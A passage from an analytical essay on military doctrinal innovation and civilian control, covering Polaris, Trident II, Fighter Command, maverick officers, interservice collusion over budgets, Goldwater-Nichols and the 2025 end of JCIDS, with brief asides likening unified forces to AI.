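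Polaris most clearly affected which weapons the United States bought and where it put them. Officials came to value forces that could absorb an attack and still retaliate, and they bought such forces, but the nuclear war plan changed far less. Building a safer missile did not necessarily lead the Air Force to rethink its purpose. *US defense policy, US Air Force doctrine and strategic nuclear weapon systems*, a Duke University doctoral thesis, concludes that between 1958 and 1964 the service never developed a doctrine adequate to deterrence with solid-fuelled missiles.

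### Trident II

By the early 1980s land-based missiles were vulnerable again. The Congressional Research Service (1981) reported that the Soviet Union had more than four times as many warheads on its intercontinental missiles as the United States had silos. American submarines at sea would largely survive an attack, so the Navy could have made nearly the same case against Minuteman as it had before.

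According to Cote, the Navy developed Trident II as a complement to the land-based missiles, because cooperation between the services had by then become institutionalised. Like Polaris, Trident II was a better weapon than the bombers and land-based missiles of its time, but land-based forces did not become more survivable afterwards. Cote therefore treats Polaris as a case of innovative doctrine and Trident II as one of stagnant doctrine.

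Trident II did give the Navy a new role. It was accurate enough to attack hardened military targets, which Polaris was not, and a 2021 summary of Graham Spinardi's *Why the US Navy went for Hard-Target Counterforce in Trident II* (1990) describes this as a major transition. The change counts as stagnation only when measured against national doctrine, which already included attacks on Soviet weapons, so Cote's result depends partly on that choice of standard.

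Cote claims only a "somewhat weaker correlation" for the second case, Trident II. His caution is sensible because he has to explain why something did not happen, and there were several possible reasons, whereas for Polaris he can trace the decisions that led from the Navy's offer to the Air Force's response.

According to Zwart (2012), planners intended to deploy 200 of the Air Force's new MX missiles in a way that would survive an attack, but the programme shrank to 50 missiles in existing, vulnerable silos. He mentions arms control, shifting nuclear strategy, a shortage of money and, in particular, a struggle between the Reagan administration and opponents in Congress. He also mentions rivalry between the services, which fits poorly with a simple account of cooperation. Congress might have kept the MX in its silos even without the Navy's restraint.

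### What two cases can show

The comparison is a good one because in both cases the same service built the same kind of weapon, at a time when national leaders worried that land-based forces were vulnerable. If civilian worry were enough to change doctrine, it should have done so both times. The comparison is Cote's best reason for giving more weight to relations between the services than to relations between civilians and officers.

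Even so, civilians did a good deal for Polaris. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy* credits the Killian panel and Burke together with the strategic case for a missile at sea. The National Security Council had adopted the panel's recommendations, and in 1958 the Defense Department gave Polaris emergency priority. Posen's theory could reasonably explain part of this, since leaders frightened by a foreign threat had asked for a new kind of force. But they asked for a missile, and the Navy worked out how to make it an alternative to the Air Force's way of deterring war.

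Stephen Rosen's theory fits Polaris less well. He holds that peacetime innovation comes from senior officers who have a new idea of how to win and who create a career path for younger officers to practise it. Change is slow because the younger officers must first rise to command. Burke was a powerful sponsor, and he kept the programme away from two Navy bureaus that were fighting over it. But Polaris went on patrol five years after he set up the Special Projects Office, too soon for a new generation of officers to have risen. The submarine community at first resisted Polaris, although it had the most to gain. Rosen's theory explains how Burke could push change through the Navy better than it explains why he hurried.

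Glenn Kent, an Air Force officer who worked on nuclear plans in the 1950s, suggests another source of the change in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*. According to Kent, an analytical insight led policymakers to put a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after an attack, ahead of limiting damage to the United States. Good analysis can persuade civilians whichever service it comes from, but in this case they could act on it more easily because the Navy had already built the submarines.

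The two cases also differed in other important ways. By the 1980s Polaris and its successors had already given the country a force that could survive a first strike, so vulnerable silos mattered less. Hardening silos was a fairly simple remedy in 1960, but twenty years later Soviet missiles were accurate enough to defeat it, and the alternatives, such as moving missiles around the countryside, were expensive and unpopular. With only two cases, the effects of these differences cannot be separated from the effect of the change in relations between the services.

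Intense rivalry does not always change doctrine. The Navy and the Air Force fought bitterly over the B-36 in 1949, but the fight produced no new nuclear doctrine. The Navy was then mostly defending a share of the Air Force's mission, whereas in 1957 it had a different way to deter war. The Polaris case is fairly strong evidence that rivalry can change doctrine, but the Trident II case only modestly supports the claim that cooperation prevents change.

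### Close air support

Close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies who are fighting friendly troops, is another test case. The Air Force neglected this work after the Pace-Finletter agreement of 1952, so the Army armed its helicopters. In the mid-1960s the Army began developing a helicopter designed for attack, and in 1966 the Air Force started work on what became the A-10, a slow, heavily armoured aircraft built for close support. Wood calls the A-10 one of the most successful weapons of its kind and credits competition from the Army for its existence.

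The order of events fits the rivalry explanation, but about 25 years passed between the agreement and the A-10's entry into service. The Vietnam War was fought during that time, and soldiers under fire needed better air support regardless of what the Army was building. The war and the rivalry probably both mattered.

Rosen uses the Army's helicopter forces as an example of change from within. Senior Army officers backed a new way of moving and fighting by air, and made aviation a career in which younger officers could rise. His explanation complements the interservice one. The Air Force's neglect gave the Army a reason to want its own aircraft, and the career path helped the idea survive in an army that other branches had long dominated.

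The Army changed more than the Air Force. It acquired a new way of fighting, with helicopters manoeuvring as part of the ground force, while the Air Force acquired an aircraft and kept most of its old priorities. According to Wood, the Air Force has kept the A-10, despite wanting to spend the money elsewhere, because it feared losing the mission. But that fear did not stop it from repeatedly asking to retire the aircraft from 2014, which Congress refused for years.

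Another air support case is the hardest for Cote's theory to explain, because the services changed doctrine by cooperating. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Army and Air Force commands began regular talks about a war in Europe. The Army's 1982 doctrine, AirLand Battle, called for attacking the later waves of a Soviet offensive before they reached the front, but the Army's own weapons could not reach most of those forces. The Air Force adopted Battlefield Air Interdiction, the bombing of enemy forces that are not yet in contact with friendly troops but will soon affect the ground battle. Army commanders were to have a say in choosing the targets.

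So rivalry is not necessary for peacetime innovation. Both services feared the growing Soviet forces in Europe, and both faced critics at home after Vietnam. The Army also stood to gain help that it could not provide for itself, and the Air Force stood to gain another use for its tactical aircraft. Successful peacetime cases seem to be rare, and this cooperation did not last. In the Gulf War of 1991, Army commanders complained about the Air Force's choice of targets, and the Air Force later dropped the category from its doctrine.

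Polaris threatened the Air Force's main mission, whereas Battlefield Air Interdiction did not threaten any service's. Two services can probably agree on a doctrine that makes both more useful. They are much less likely to agree on one that would make either less important, and civilians most need a rival service for that kind of change.

### When innovation weakens a force

A new doctrine can be worse than the old one. Kuo argues in *Dangerous Changes* that innovation is most likely to reduce military effectiveness when a state's commitments already exceed its resources. The armed forces then take money from methods that work to pay for an unproven one. Between the world wars, the British army created armoured brigades made up almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with little help from infantry or artillery. The brigades fared badly in North Africa against German forces that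 combined all three.

This is a serious problem for the theory that rivalry is good for doctrine, because a service that fears for its budget is under the kind of pressure that worries Kuo. The US Army was in that position in the 1950s, when Eisenhower's defence policy favoured the Air Force. It reorganised each of its divisions into five dispersed battle groups to fight on a nuclear battlefield, then abandoned the arrangement within a few years. Rosen reported finding no clear case of a bad American innovation despite an extensive search. The Army's reorganisation looks like one, and competition for money helped to produce it.

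Polaris did what the Navy had promised, but other parts of the Navy paid for it. Burke had understood that the money would come from outside the normal Navy budget, but it did not. The Naval History and Heritage Command reports that Polaris absorbed 97 per cent of the growth in the Navy's budget between fiscal years 1956 and 1961. The Navy cancelled two other missiles and a seaplane bomber. Its active fleet shrank from 967 ships in July 1957 to 812 three years later, though many of the ships were ageing anyway. In 1968, during the Vietnam War, two-thirds of the Navy's attack submarines still dated from the Second World War.

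Civilians accepted the Navy's offer without taking the money from the Air Force, whose weakness the offer exposed. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had both worked in the Pentagon in the 1960s, wrote in 1971 that cutting Air Force bombers would have been more logical. A service that expects to pay for its own new mission has less reason to propose one, and its rival has less reason to respond.

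## Maverick officers as civilian allies

When no rival service offers civilians an alternative, they may still find one inside the service they want to change. Posen's theory requires only a frightened government, an officer willing to break with his colleagues and one service, so it could apply even in a country that had merged its army, navy and air force.

### Why civilians need an officer

Posen argues that a doctrine can endanger a state by failing to serve the state's political aims or by falling behind changes in politics, technology and enemy capabilities. Political leaders have little reason to look for either problem until they start to fear defeat.

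Political leaders set the aims, so they can often see when a doctrine doesn't serve those aims. A minister whose country hopes to survive a long war, for example, can ask why its air force is buying mostly bombers. But according to an article in Small Wars Journal, Posen argues that policymakers lack the knowledge to develop a new doctrine, so they have to rely on military professionals who already agree that change is necessary.

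A maverick officer can give a minister knowledge, a worked-out alternative and professional cover. Knowledge lets the minister question what the service tells him. If the air staff claims that fighters can't catch bombers, an officer who has run the trials knows how many they caught. A worked-out alternative goes further than criticism by setting out what to buy, how to organise it and how to train people to use it. Cover matters because a minister who overrules his service will take the blame if the war goes badly. With a respected officer on his side, he can present the quarrel as one between professionals. One officer may not be able to supply all three, since a retired general with the standing to provide cover may know little about current weapons, and a major who knows them well may lack that standing.

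Few officers volunteer to be civilians' allies. The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest that dependence on one employer and the stress on loyalty and the chain of command encourage officers to settle disputes in private, where outsiders cannot get involved. Loyalty helps hold a unit together in battle, but in peacetime it can easily become conformity. An article from NDU Press (2024) adds that believers in existing doctrine tend to see innovators as deviants, and that the word "maverick" itself implies this.

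### Fighter Command

Between the world wars, most leaders of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) believed that bombing would decide the next war. Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF from 1919 to 1930, expected bombers to cripple an enemy's industry and cause social upheaval. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation*, he argued against buying fighters even after he retired. The military historian Allan Mallinson writes that few officers won promotion without embracing the bomber doctrine. Politicians also liked the doctrine because a bomber force seemed a much cheaper way to deter Germany than an army. A 1923 plan for the home air force called for 35 bomber squadrons and only 17 fighter squadrons.

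As Germany rearmed, ministers began to worry more about surviving an attack. In March 1936 the government made Thomas Inskip, a barrister, its Minister for the Coordination of Defence. In December 1937 he persuaded the cabinet to give fighters a larger share of the money, and The Strategy Bridge reports that he bought more of them than the RAF had requested. Inskip wanted Britain to withstand a knock-out blow in the first weeks and then use its command of the sea to exhaust Germany. Fighters were also cheaper and easier to build than bombers, so industry could keep replacing them in a long war.

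More fighters would help only if they could find the bombers. Fighters of the time could not stay in the air for long, and Britain had far too few to patrol its whole coast. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who became the first head of Fighter Command in July 1936, built a system that let pilots wait on the ground until they were needed. Radar stations on the coast detected aircraft over the sea and telephoned their positions to his headquarters, where staff compared the reports and worked out a single track for each raid. The radar faced out to sea, so once the bombers had crossed the coast, volunteers of the Observer Corps followed them by eye and ear. Controllers in local operations rooms received all this information and guided the fighters towards the raid by radio.

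Civilian scientists led by Robert Watson-Watt developed the radar, and Henry Tizard, the head of Imperial College London, chaired the committee that directed air defence research. Ministers therefore had technical advice from outside the officer corps and were less ignorant than Posen's argument assumes. But the scientists could not have turned radar into a working defence by themselves. From 1936 they worked with RAF pilots at Biggin Hill, an airfield near London, to learn how a controller on the ground could steer fighters towards a moving formation.

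### Was Dowding a maverick?

Mallinson describes Dowding as one of the few senior RAF officers who doubted the bomber doctrine, at least in public, and writes that he got the job of creating Fighter Command "almost by default". In 1937 the government passed him over for the top post in the service.

But Dowding was an insider. From 1930 he sat on the Air Council, the RAF's governing board, where he was responsible for research, and he backed radar from that position after insisting on a practical demonstration. Posen's maverick gives his ideas to a minister, who forces them on the service, whereas Dowding already had the authority to carry out many of his own. A second article in Small Wars Journal calls him the rare leader who implemented the innovation he had conceived.

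Rosen (1994), in *Winning the Next War*, reads this case differently, arguing that the air force had been building air defence itself. The dates give this reading a good deal of support. By 1918 observers around London were already telephoning reports of German raiders to a central operations room, and the Observer Corps dates from 1925. The Air Ministry set up Tizard's committee, and the RAF's Hurricane and Spitfire fighters had both flown before Inskip took office. Fighter Command had existed for 17 months when the cabinet accepted Inskip's argument. An article in Military Strategy Magazine also stresses that Britain had long prepared for the battle fought in 1940, while Germany had not.

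Rosen's account is the better explanation of how the RAF learned to intercept bombers, but it explains less well why the RAF had so many fighters, because the air staff would have spent more of the money on bombers. Inskip's argument about cost and sea power did not depend on Dowding, but buying extra fighters made sense only because Dowding and Tizard had found a way to use them. The episode is good evidence that civilians can change a service's priorities when some of its officers have already developed an alternative, though it does little to show that a minister can create a new doctrine by finding a maverick.

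Germany fits Posen's theory more closely. Heinz Guderian, an infantry and communications officer, developed armoured warfare with a minority of like-minded colleagues while much of the army resisted, and Hitler supported him enthusiastically. A maverick can be as useful to a leader planning a conquest as to one who fears an attack.

Dowding later resisted his civilian leaders as well. In May 1940 Winston Churchill, the new prime minister, wanted more fighter squadrons for the battle in France. Dowding replied in writing that he needed 52 squadrons to defend Britain and had the equivalent of only 36 left. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, they disagreed openly at an important meeting, after which Churchill had to stop asking and never forgave Dowding. Dowding was used to being in the minority, and his unwelcome advice was probably right.

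That November the government replaced Dowding with Sholto Douglas. Critics blamed Dowding for failing to stop German bombing at night and for not settling a dispute among his commanders over tactics. HistoryNet quotes Arthur Harris, who later led Bomber Command, as saying that Dowding had won one of history's decisive battles and been sacked for it. Fighter Command kept Dowding's system of radar stations and operations rooms, because by then thousands of people knew how to run it.

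### Gardner's success and Mitchell's failure

Trevor Gardner, a civilian official responsible for research in the US Air Force, followed Posen's pattern more closely than Inskip did. Edmund Beard's history *Developing the ICBM* (1976) describes a service that preferred bombers and was slow to develop an intercontinental missile. One obstacle was the Air Force's own requirement that the missile land within 1,500 feet of its target, an accuracy far beyond the guidance systems of the time.

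In 1953 Gardner brought in a committee of scientists under the mathematician John von Neumann. The committee reported in February 1954 that hydrogen bombs would soon be light enough for a missile to carry, and so powerful that a miss of two or three miles would matter much less. The Air Force could therefore relax its accuracy requirement, and the missile became practical. Gardner then had the programme reorganised around Brigadier General Bernard Schriever, who shared his views, with a new headquarters in California that bypassed much of the usual bureaucracy.

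Gardner resigned in early 1956 because he thought the government was spending too little on missiles, but the programme continued without him. The first Atlas missiles were on alert by the end of 1959, and Schriever became a four-star general. Gardner had given the work to people who already believed in missiles, so he did not need to win over the bomber commanders. But he changed what the Air Force bought much more than how it planned to fight, and the new missiles joined the bombers in the same massive nuclear war plan.

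Brigadier General Billy Mitchell had no such patron. After the First World War he campaigned for an American air force independent of the Army, and he took his case directly to the public. *The Paths of Heaven* (Meilinger, 1997) counts five books, dozens of articles and scores of newspaper opinion pieces by him. In September 1925, after a Navy airship crashed, Mitchell accused the War and Navy Departments of criminal negligence. A court martial convicted him of insubordination, and he resigned early in 1926.

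Mitchell had many ideas and was willing to dissent, but civilians had little reason to risk backing him. No enemy had bombers that could reach the United States, and President Coolidge wanted to keep defence spending low. Mitchell also made needless enemies. Meilinger thinks Mitchell's near-neurotic hatred of the Navy distorted his writing and left lasting animosity between the services. He concludes that Mitchell was both one of the best and one of the worst things to happen to American airpower.

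Mitchell's attacks may have helped civilians in a way he didn't intend. Meilinger tentatively suggests that the attacks forced the Navy to adapt, making Mitchell the father of naval aviation as well as of interservice rivalry. But the Navy had other reasons to build aircraft carriers. A 1922 treaty restricted battleships and left room for carriers, and Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain, was promoting aviation from inside the service. His aviators thought of themselves as sailors first, and they gained ground with surprisingly little conflict.

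Mitchell's followers, including Hap Arnold and Carl Spaatz, stayed in the Army and led its air forces in the Second World War. Change thus came as Rosen expects, through the promotion of younger officers who shared Mitchell's ideas, about 15 years after Mitchell had left the Army.

### When the maverick is wrong

A maverick officer may know much more than the minister who backs him and still be wrong. From the late 1960s, a small group of American officers and civilian analysts known as the Fighter Mafia argued that the Air Force was buying aircraft that were too complex and expensive. Their best-known member was Colonel John Boyd, a fighter pilot. The group later found allies in Congress, including Senator Gary Hart, and became part of a wider campaign for military reform.

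Sayers, in *On (Maneuver) War*, argues that the group was badly wrong about aircraft. He is a former Air Force officer who openly dislikes the reformers, but some of his arguments are easy to check. One reformer claimed that a force of simple F-5 fighters would be ten times as effective as a force of F-15s, because the Air Force could buy five F-5s for the price of one F-15 and each would fly twice as often. Sayers replies that the F-5 was a daytime fighter, unsuited to typical European weather, and that Congress would probably have bought one F-5 for each cancelled F-15, not five. That would cut the supposed advantage from ten to two. If bad weather also kept the F-5 out of half the fighting, the advantage would disappear, even if an F-5 were as good as an F-15 in each fight.

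Sayers also blames the reformers for keeping modern electronics out of the A-10, which the Air Force later had to add to the whole fleet. Wood, who admires the A-10, evidently judges it by different standards. Sayers's other main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, which he thinks proved the reformers wrong about American weapons on almost every point. But he says elsewhere that changes to the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle had made it less mobile, and that nobody noticed because the Iraqi troops were so weak. Fighting such a weak opponent could also have hidden faults in other American weapons.

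Even Sayers credits Boyd with two excellent ideas: a precise way to compare how well two fighters manoeuvre, and the theory that a side which acts quickly and decisively can force its opponent into increasingly inappropriate reactions. But a senator who trusted Boyd because he was right about manoeuvre had no assurance that Boyd's friends were right about the F-15. Civilians who turn to a maverick get a second expert opinion, but they still can't check the technical claims themselves.

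The reformers helped persuade Congress to create a Pentagon office that independently tests weapons under something like combat conditions. Sayers criticises its early work but thinks the office has since proved useful. Civilians can use its test results whether or not the reformers were right about any particular aircraft.

### Doctrine that changes without civilians

Gallo (2018) challenges Posen more broadly in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*. He compares the US Army and Marine Corps from the end of the Second World War to 2001 and finds that civilian intervention was neither necessary nor sufficient for a new doctrine. The Army changed its doctrine five times in those years, only once in wartime.

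Three of the five changes were fundamental: the reorganisation for atomic warfare in the 1950s, the Active Defense doctrine of 1976, and the AirLand Battle doctrine of the 1980s. The other two affected the Army's principles more than its practice. One was the counterinsurgency doctrine of the 1960s, which President Kennedy had pressed the Army hard to develop. The Army published new manuals, but Kennedy could not make it value guerrilla warfare, and in Vietnam it kept to search and destroy.

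Gallo agrees with Posen that foreign threats drive changes in doctrine, but in his account officers respond to them without waiting for a minister to intervene. His evidence comes from two services in one country, however, and all three of the Army's fundamental changes left it preparing for a major conventional or atomic land war. Gallo also finds that services consistently try to establish a monopoly over warfare in their own domain. A service can probably revise its doctrine unaided when the revision protects its main mission. Civilian pressure is likely to matter more when a service must put its favourite mission second, as Inskip asked the RAF to do.

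### What a maverick needs

These cases suggest that a maverick needs independent knowledge, a willingness to dissent, access, and protection. Independent knowledge is evidence that the service's leaders don't control. Dowding had trial results, and Gardner and Schriever had the scientists' new estimates of warhead weight. An officer who has only the official analysis may reject its conclusion but will struggle to show where it went wrong. An AI system with only that analysis would have the same problem, if it could dissent at all.

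Willingness to dissent depends partly on what an officer has to lose. Dowding was 54 when he took over Fighter Command and had little further to rise. A captain with 20 years of promotions ahead of him has much more reason to keep quiet.

For a maverick officer, access means reaching a civilian with the power to act. Schriever had an ally in Gardner, and in 1955 the two men briefed Eisenhower, who gave their missile the highest national priority. Mitchell reached millions of newspaper readers but could not win over the president. A superior can also block that access, as General Taylor did when he refused to forward memoranda he disagreed with.

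Protection is the hardest of the four to arrange, because services largely control their own promotions. Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had made many enemies in the service, and promotion boards twice passed him over for admiral. He would have had to retire, but his supporters in Congress intervened, and he became a rear admiral in 1953. He then stayed in uniform until 1982 and personally interviewed the officers who wanted to serve on nuclear ships, so his ideas, unlike Mitchell's, did not depend on other people's promotion decisions. But civilians had also created another of Tullock's barons, whom several presidents found very hard to remove.

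## When services collude or are merged

A president can lose the benefits of rivalry even if the services stay separate. If the army, navy and air force each decide that public quarrels hurt them more than they help, they will settle disputes privately and present civilians with a common position. A merger goes further by placing them under one commander. Collusion and mergers have both happened, and they are the closest human evidence of what unifying the forces under AI might do to civilian leverage.

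### Why rivals go quiet

Suppose three services each receive $100 billion a year. If they support one another's requests, Congress raises the total by 6 per cent and each gains $6 billion. A service that exposes a rival's failing weapon might win $4 billion of the rival's money, but the quarrel makes Congress doubt all three and withhold the increase. The accuser gains $4 billion instead of $6 billion, and the rival will probably retaliate next year. Under a fixed ceiling there is no increase to lose, so the accusation pays. But if civilians always give each service a third of the money, the accuser gains nothing from a rival's failure, whether the total rises or falls.

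In a CSIS commentary, Benjamin Friedman compares colluding services to firms that fix prices, except that the collusion hurts taxpayers rather than consumers. Services should find it easier than firms to keep such an agreement. A firm can cheat by secretly offering one customer a discount, but a service that denounces a rival's aircraft at a hearing is caught at once. Price-fixing is also illegal, while the military encourages cooperation between services. Officers need joint experience for promotion and hear cooperation praised throughout their careers.

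The political scientist Sharon Weiner, author of *Managing the Military* (2022), traces the American arrangement to the budget fights of the 1950s, when public disputes brought civilians into decisions that the services wanted to keep for themselves. In a passage that Friedman quotes, she writes that in the 1960s the services "developed routines that encouraged compromise and internalized dissent". As a result, civilians heard less about the services' disagreements.

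Some officers have defended fixed budget shares fairly openly. When defence cuts loomed in the early 2010s, Army leaders warned against disturbing what The National Interest calls the "golden ratio", under which each service got a constant share of the budget outside war spending. General James Amos, the Marine commandant, worried that cuts would threaten jointness. The Cato Institute's *Reviving Interservice Competition* describes a similar worry from Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about ending fixed shares. General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief, disagreed and said he would accept a new strategy that hurt some services more than others. His service stood to gain from the likely change in strategy, so he had less reason than the Army to defend the arrangement.

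### Shares of money and command

Budget figures support part of this account. The Heritage Foundation's *Carving Up the Defense Budget* gives the services' average budget shares for two earlier periods, and the trade publication Breaking Defense gives their shares of the 2020 budget request. In the table, the three shares are rescaled to add up to 100, apart from rounding, because defence-wide agencies took a growing part of the total.

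| Period | Air Force | Navy and Marines | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–64 | 44% | 30% | 27% |
| Decade after the Vietnam War | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| 2020 request, without war funding | 36% | 36% | 28% |

The Air Force's share fell by about ten points after the 1950s, when Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear bombing had favoured it. No share changes by more than about two points between the last two rows, although the Cold War ended in the meantime. The averages don't show changes within each period, such as the Army getting much more during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Air Force's budget also includes classified money that it passes on to other agencies.

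Stable budget shares do not prove that the services colluded. CSIS dates the practice to the Kennedy administration, so civilians helped create it. A government whose strategy hasn't changed may also sensibly keep spending in the same proportions.

The end of the Cold War is a better test, because the main enemy had disappeared. In Weiner's account, as Feaver (2023) describes it in *Review Essay 84*, Democrats in Congress wanted to design a new force from scratch. They might have asked whether all four services needed their own air forces, or whether the country needed two land forces. General Colin Powell, the chairman, acted first, proposing to cut the budget by 25 per cent, in proportion across the services. Civilians had a clear reason to hear competing proposals, but Powell offered them a single one that kept the old bargain among the services. Feaver cautions that Powell may simply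 have agreed with the services, in which case they did not force the plan on him.

When budgets fell again in the 2010s, the services again took roughly equal cuts. Weiner had expected them to make separate deals with Congress, but found that they did not. Shrinking budgets had helped to start the B-36 dispute in 1949, but they did not restart open rivalry in either later period. A shrinking budget gives a service a reason to attack its rivals only if it thinks civilians will move money from one service to another.

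The services seem to share out high commands in much the same way. Rumbaugh (2014), in *The Best Man for the Job?*, counted which service held each combatant command in each year. The record since 1986 fits a pattern in which the Army, Navy and Air Force each get three commands in ten and the Marines get one. Donald Rumsfeld, defence secretary from 2001 to 2006, tried to break the services' hold on these posts. Yet in the years Rumbaugh assigns to him, the Army had 18 command-years, the Navy 18, the Air Force 19 and the Marines 8. The sample is small and may fit other patterns too, but a secretary who set out to ignore service claims would probably not have produced such even numbers by accident.

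### What rivalry costs in war

The strongest argument for unity comes from operations. In November 1943 the US Army's Chief of Staff, George Marshall, proposed a single department of war. According to Lofgren (2017), in *History of Thought in Defense Acquisitions*, Marshall blamed the existing system for duplication that the two services' leaders had not prevented despite earnest efforts to cooperate. But the Army did not always favor unity. According to Wood, it opposed a single Pacific command under the Navy, partly because this would have increased the Navy's share of the budget.

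Two later failures led to the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. The attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in April 1980 used Navy helicopters, mostly Marine pilots, Air Force transport aircraft and Army commandos. They had never rehearsed the entire operation together. Too few helicopters reached the meeting point in working order, so the commander called off the mission. A helicopter then hit a transport aircraft, and eight men died. Dust and mechanical faults were responsible for much of this, and a unified command might have failed too. In Grenada in 1983, poor coordination between the services was more clearly to blame. Army units had trouble reaching Navy ships by radio, and Navy aircraft attacked an Army command post by mistake, wounding 17 soldiers.

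The act strengthened the combatant commands and made the chairman the president's principal military adviser in place of the chiefs as a committee. Most observers agree that American forces have fought together better since then, but service interests still affected operations. Wood points out that in the Gulf War of 1991 the Army and Marines had separate areas and squabbled over them, while the Air Force, nominally in charge of most air operations, had to contend with everyone else's priorities. Rumbaugh cites the journalist Rajiv Chandrasekaran on Afghanistan, where the Marine commandant set conditions for sending his troops that effectively ruled out Kandahar. They went to Helmand, a less important province, and Chandrasekaran thought this wasted more than a year of the war.

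### The case for one strong adviser

Before 1986 the chiefs usually tried to give unanimous advice. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, told Congress that civilians almost always disregarded it. General David Jones, who had called for reform in 1982 while still chairman, had a similar complaint. When every service has approved a paper, a president learns very little from it about the options they discarded to reach agreement. If each chief supports the others' favourite weapons in return for support for his own, the president learns no more from several advisers than he would from one.

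A strong chairman can tell the president what he thinks without first bargaining over every sentence, and can set out the costs of a choice that would hurt one service. Feaver observes that political leaders are increasingly distracted, which gives an advantage to an adviser who speaks with a single voice. A president in a crisis may not have time to judge between four partisan plans, and the arguments over Vietnam in 1964 showed that civilians can hear a disagreement without being able to resolve it.

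The act also kept a way for a chief to dissent. If a chief submits an opinion that differs from the chairman's advice, the chairman must present both. This rule would have made it harder for Maxwell Taylor to hold back General Greene's dissent.

Friedman accepts unified operational commands but objects to management jointness, including the joint planning, requirements and doctrine that spread through the Pentagon in the decade after the act. When services disagree, a president can usually find some officers who will defend his decision before Congress. He has no such allies if the chairman speaks for all the services and opposes him.

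The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. By Friedman's own account, the services had been colluding for about 20 years before 1986, so Goldwater-Nichols cannot have started it. When the chairman's advice replaced advice bargained out in committee, civilians probably lost little information at first. Whether they gained any depends on how independent the chairman is.

Weiner doubts that the chairman is very independent, because much of his influence depends on the chiefs' support. Rumsfeld's attempt to make the forces smaller and more agile is one of her better cases, since the services delayed it and the chairman who grew close to Rumsfeld lost influence with them. But the Iraq war also consumed the Pentagon's attention, and Feaver wonders whether service resistance alone would have stopped Rumsfeld. He also points out that all three of Weiner's modern cases concern spending,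 where the reformers always expected the services to stay powerful. He thinks the chairman has considerable freedom in military operations. If both are right, a single adviser is most useful to a president during a war and least useful when the president is choosing forces for the next one, which is also when the services have the most to hide.

### Did merging the departments raise spending?

The economist William Niskanen thought that merging competing government bureaus would make them more expensive. Congress would find it harder to learn what a service should cost, and officials who had competed by showing they were efficient would instead work together to increase demand for what they all supplied.

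Niskanen (1975) tested this in *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, using figures for fiscal years 1948 to 1973 from several American departments, including the Department of Defense, which took its present form in 1949. His equation predicted defence spending from total federal spending, defence's share of it the year before, the number of troops overseas, and a variable equal to one after the merger and zero before it. In the logarithmic equation, that variable had a coefficient of 0.293, which means that spending after the merger was about 34 per cent higher than otherwise expected (e^0.293 = 1.34). Leaving out the troop numbers raised the estimate to 53 per cent.

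Wood calls this the strongest of Niskanen's results on mergers, but it is weak evidence. Only about two of the 26 years came before the merger, and both fell between demobilisation after the Second World War and the start of the Korean War. Niskanen conceded that growing demand for defence might explain both the merger and the spending. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, thought a better test would measure how demand for a bureau's output responds to its price. He found little support for Niskanen's theory in such studies, although most covered state and local governments.

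A more basic objection is that Niskanen measured spending after the services got a common department, during some of their fiercest competition. The Army, Navy and Air Force kept separate budgets after 1949, and Polaris was still to come. A full merger could have a quite different effect.

### The end of the joint requirements process

The Pentagon recently reversed one form of joint management, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). From 2003, JCIDS reviewed the requirements for new weapons, which state what each weapon has to do. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council oversaw the process (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo*, 2025). Its members are the vice chiefs of the services, under the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

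Each vice chief could in principle use his expertise to question the others' proposals, but he also needed their approval for his own service's weapons, which gave him a reason to be lenient. Rumbaugh quotes the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, which in 2009 found no case in which JCIDS had significantly altered a service's original proposal. That fits collusion well, though it could also mean that services dropped their weakest ideas before submitting them.

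Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS on 20 August 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. Their stated aim was to field new weapons faster, not to revive rivalry, but the order pleased some longtime critics of central control. Greenwalt (2025) welcomed it in *JCIDS is dead. Thank God. Here’s what comes next*. Sapolsky and Gholz had argued in *The Defense Monopoly* (1999) that centralised procurement stifles innovation and competition.

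The Office of the Secretary of War's memorandum *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (7 November 2025) sets out the new system. (The administration now calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) Each service decides its own requirements. The council ranks the most important problems facing the forces as a whole, and a new board recommends how to spend a reserve of money on them. The deputy secretary, a civilian, and the vice chairman co-lead the board, which can also propose changing or ending a single service's programme in exceptional cases. Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 ended the council's validation of service requirements, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary*.

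According to MHSRS's slides, *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, the new process took effect on 15 January 2026 and no longer requires consensus. Officials are supposed to encourage "productive disagreement" instead. The new process could help civilians, since the services can compete for the reserve and a civilian helps to award it. But the memorandum does not fix the size of the reserve, and the services could agree to share it as they have shared other money. Because each service sets its own requirements, its rivals also see less of its work before it commits to a weapon. The change will bring back useful rivalry only if the board sometimes gives one service money that another wanted.

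### The Soviet General Staff

In the Soviet Union, the services stayed separate but one military staff controlled what civilians heard. The five services, which included separate forces for strategic missiles and air defence, competed for resources. In the early 1970s Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the navy, published a long series of articles on why a great power needed strength at sea. But army officers dominated the General Staff, which controlled military planning and most of the data. The Communist Party's leaders had few civilian experts who could challenge the General Staff.

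Even senior Soviet diplomats knew little about their own country's weapons. During the arms talks with the United States that began in 1969, General Nikolai Ogarkov reportedly asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of Soviet civilians.

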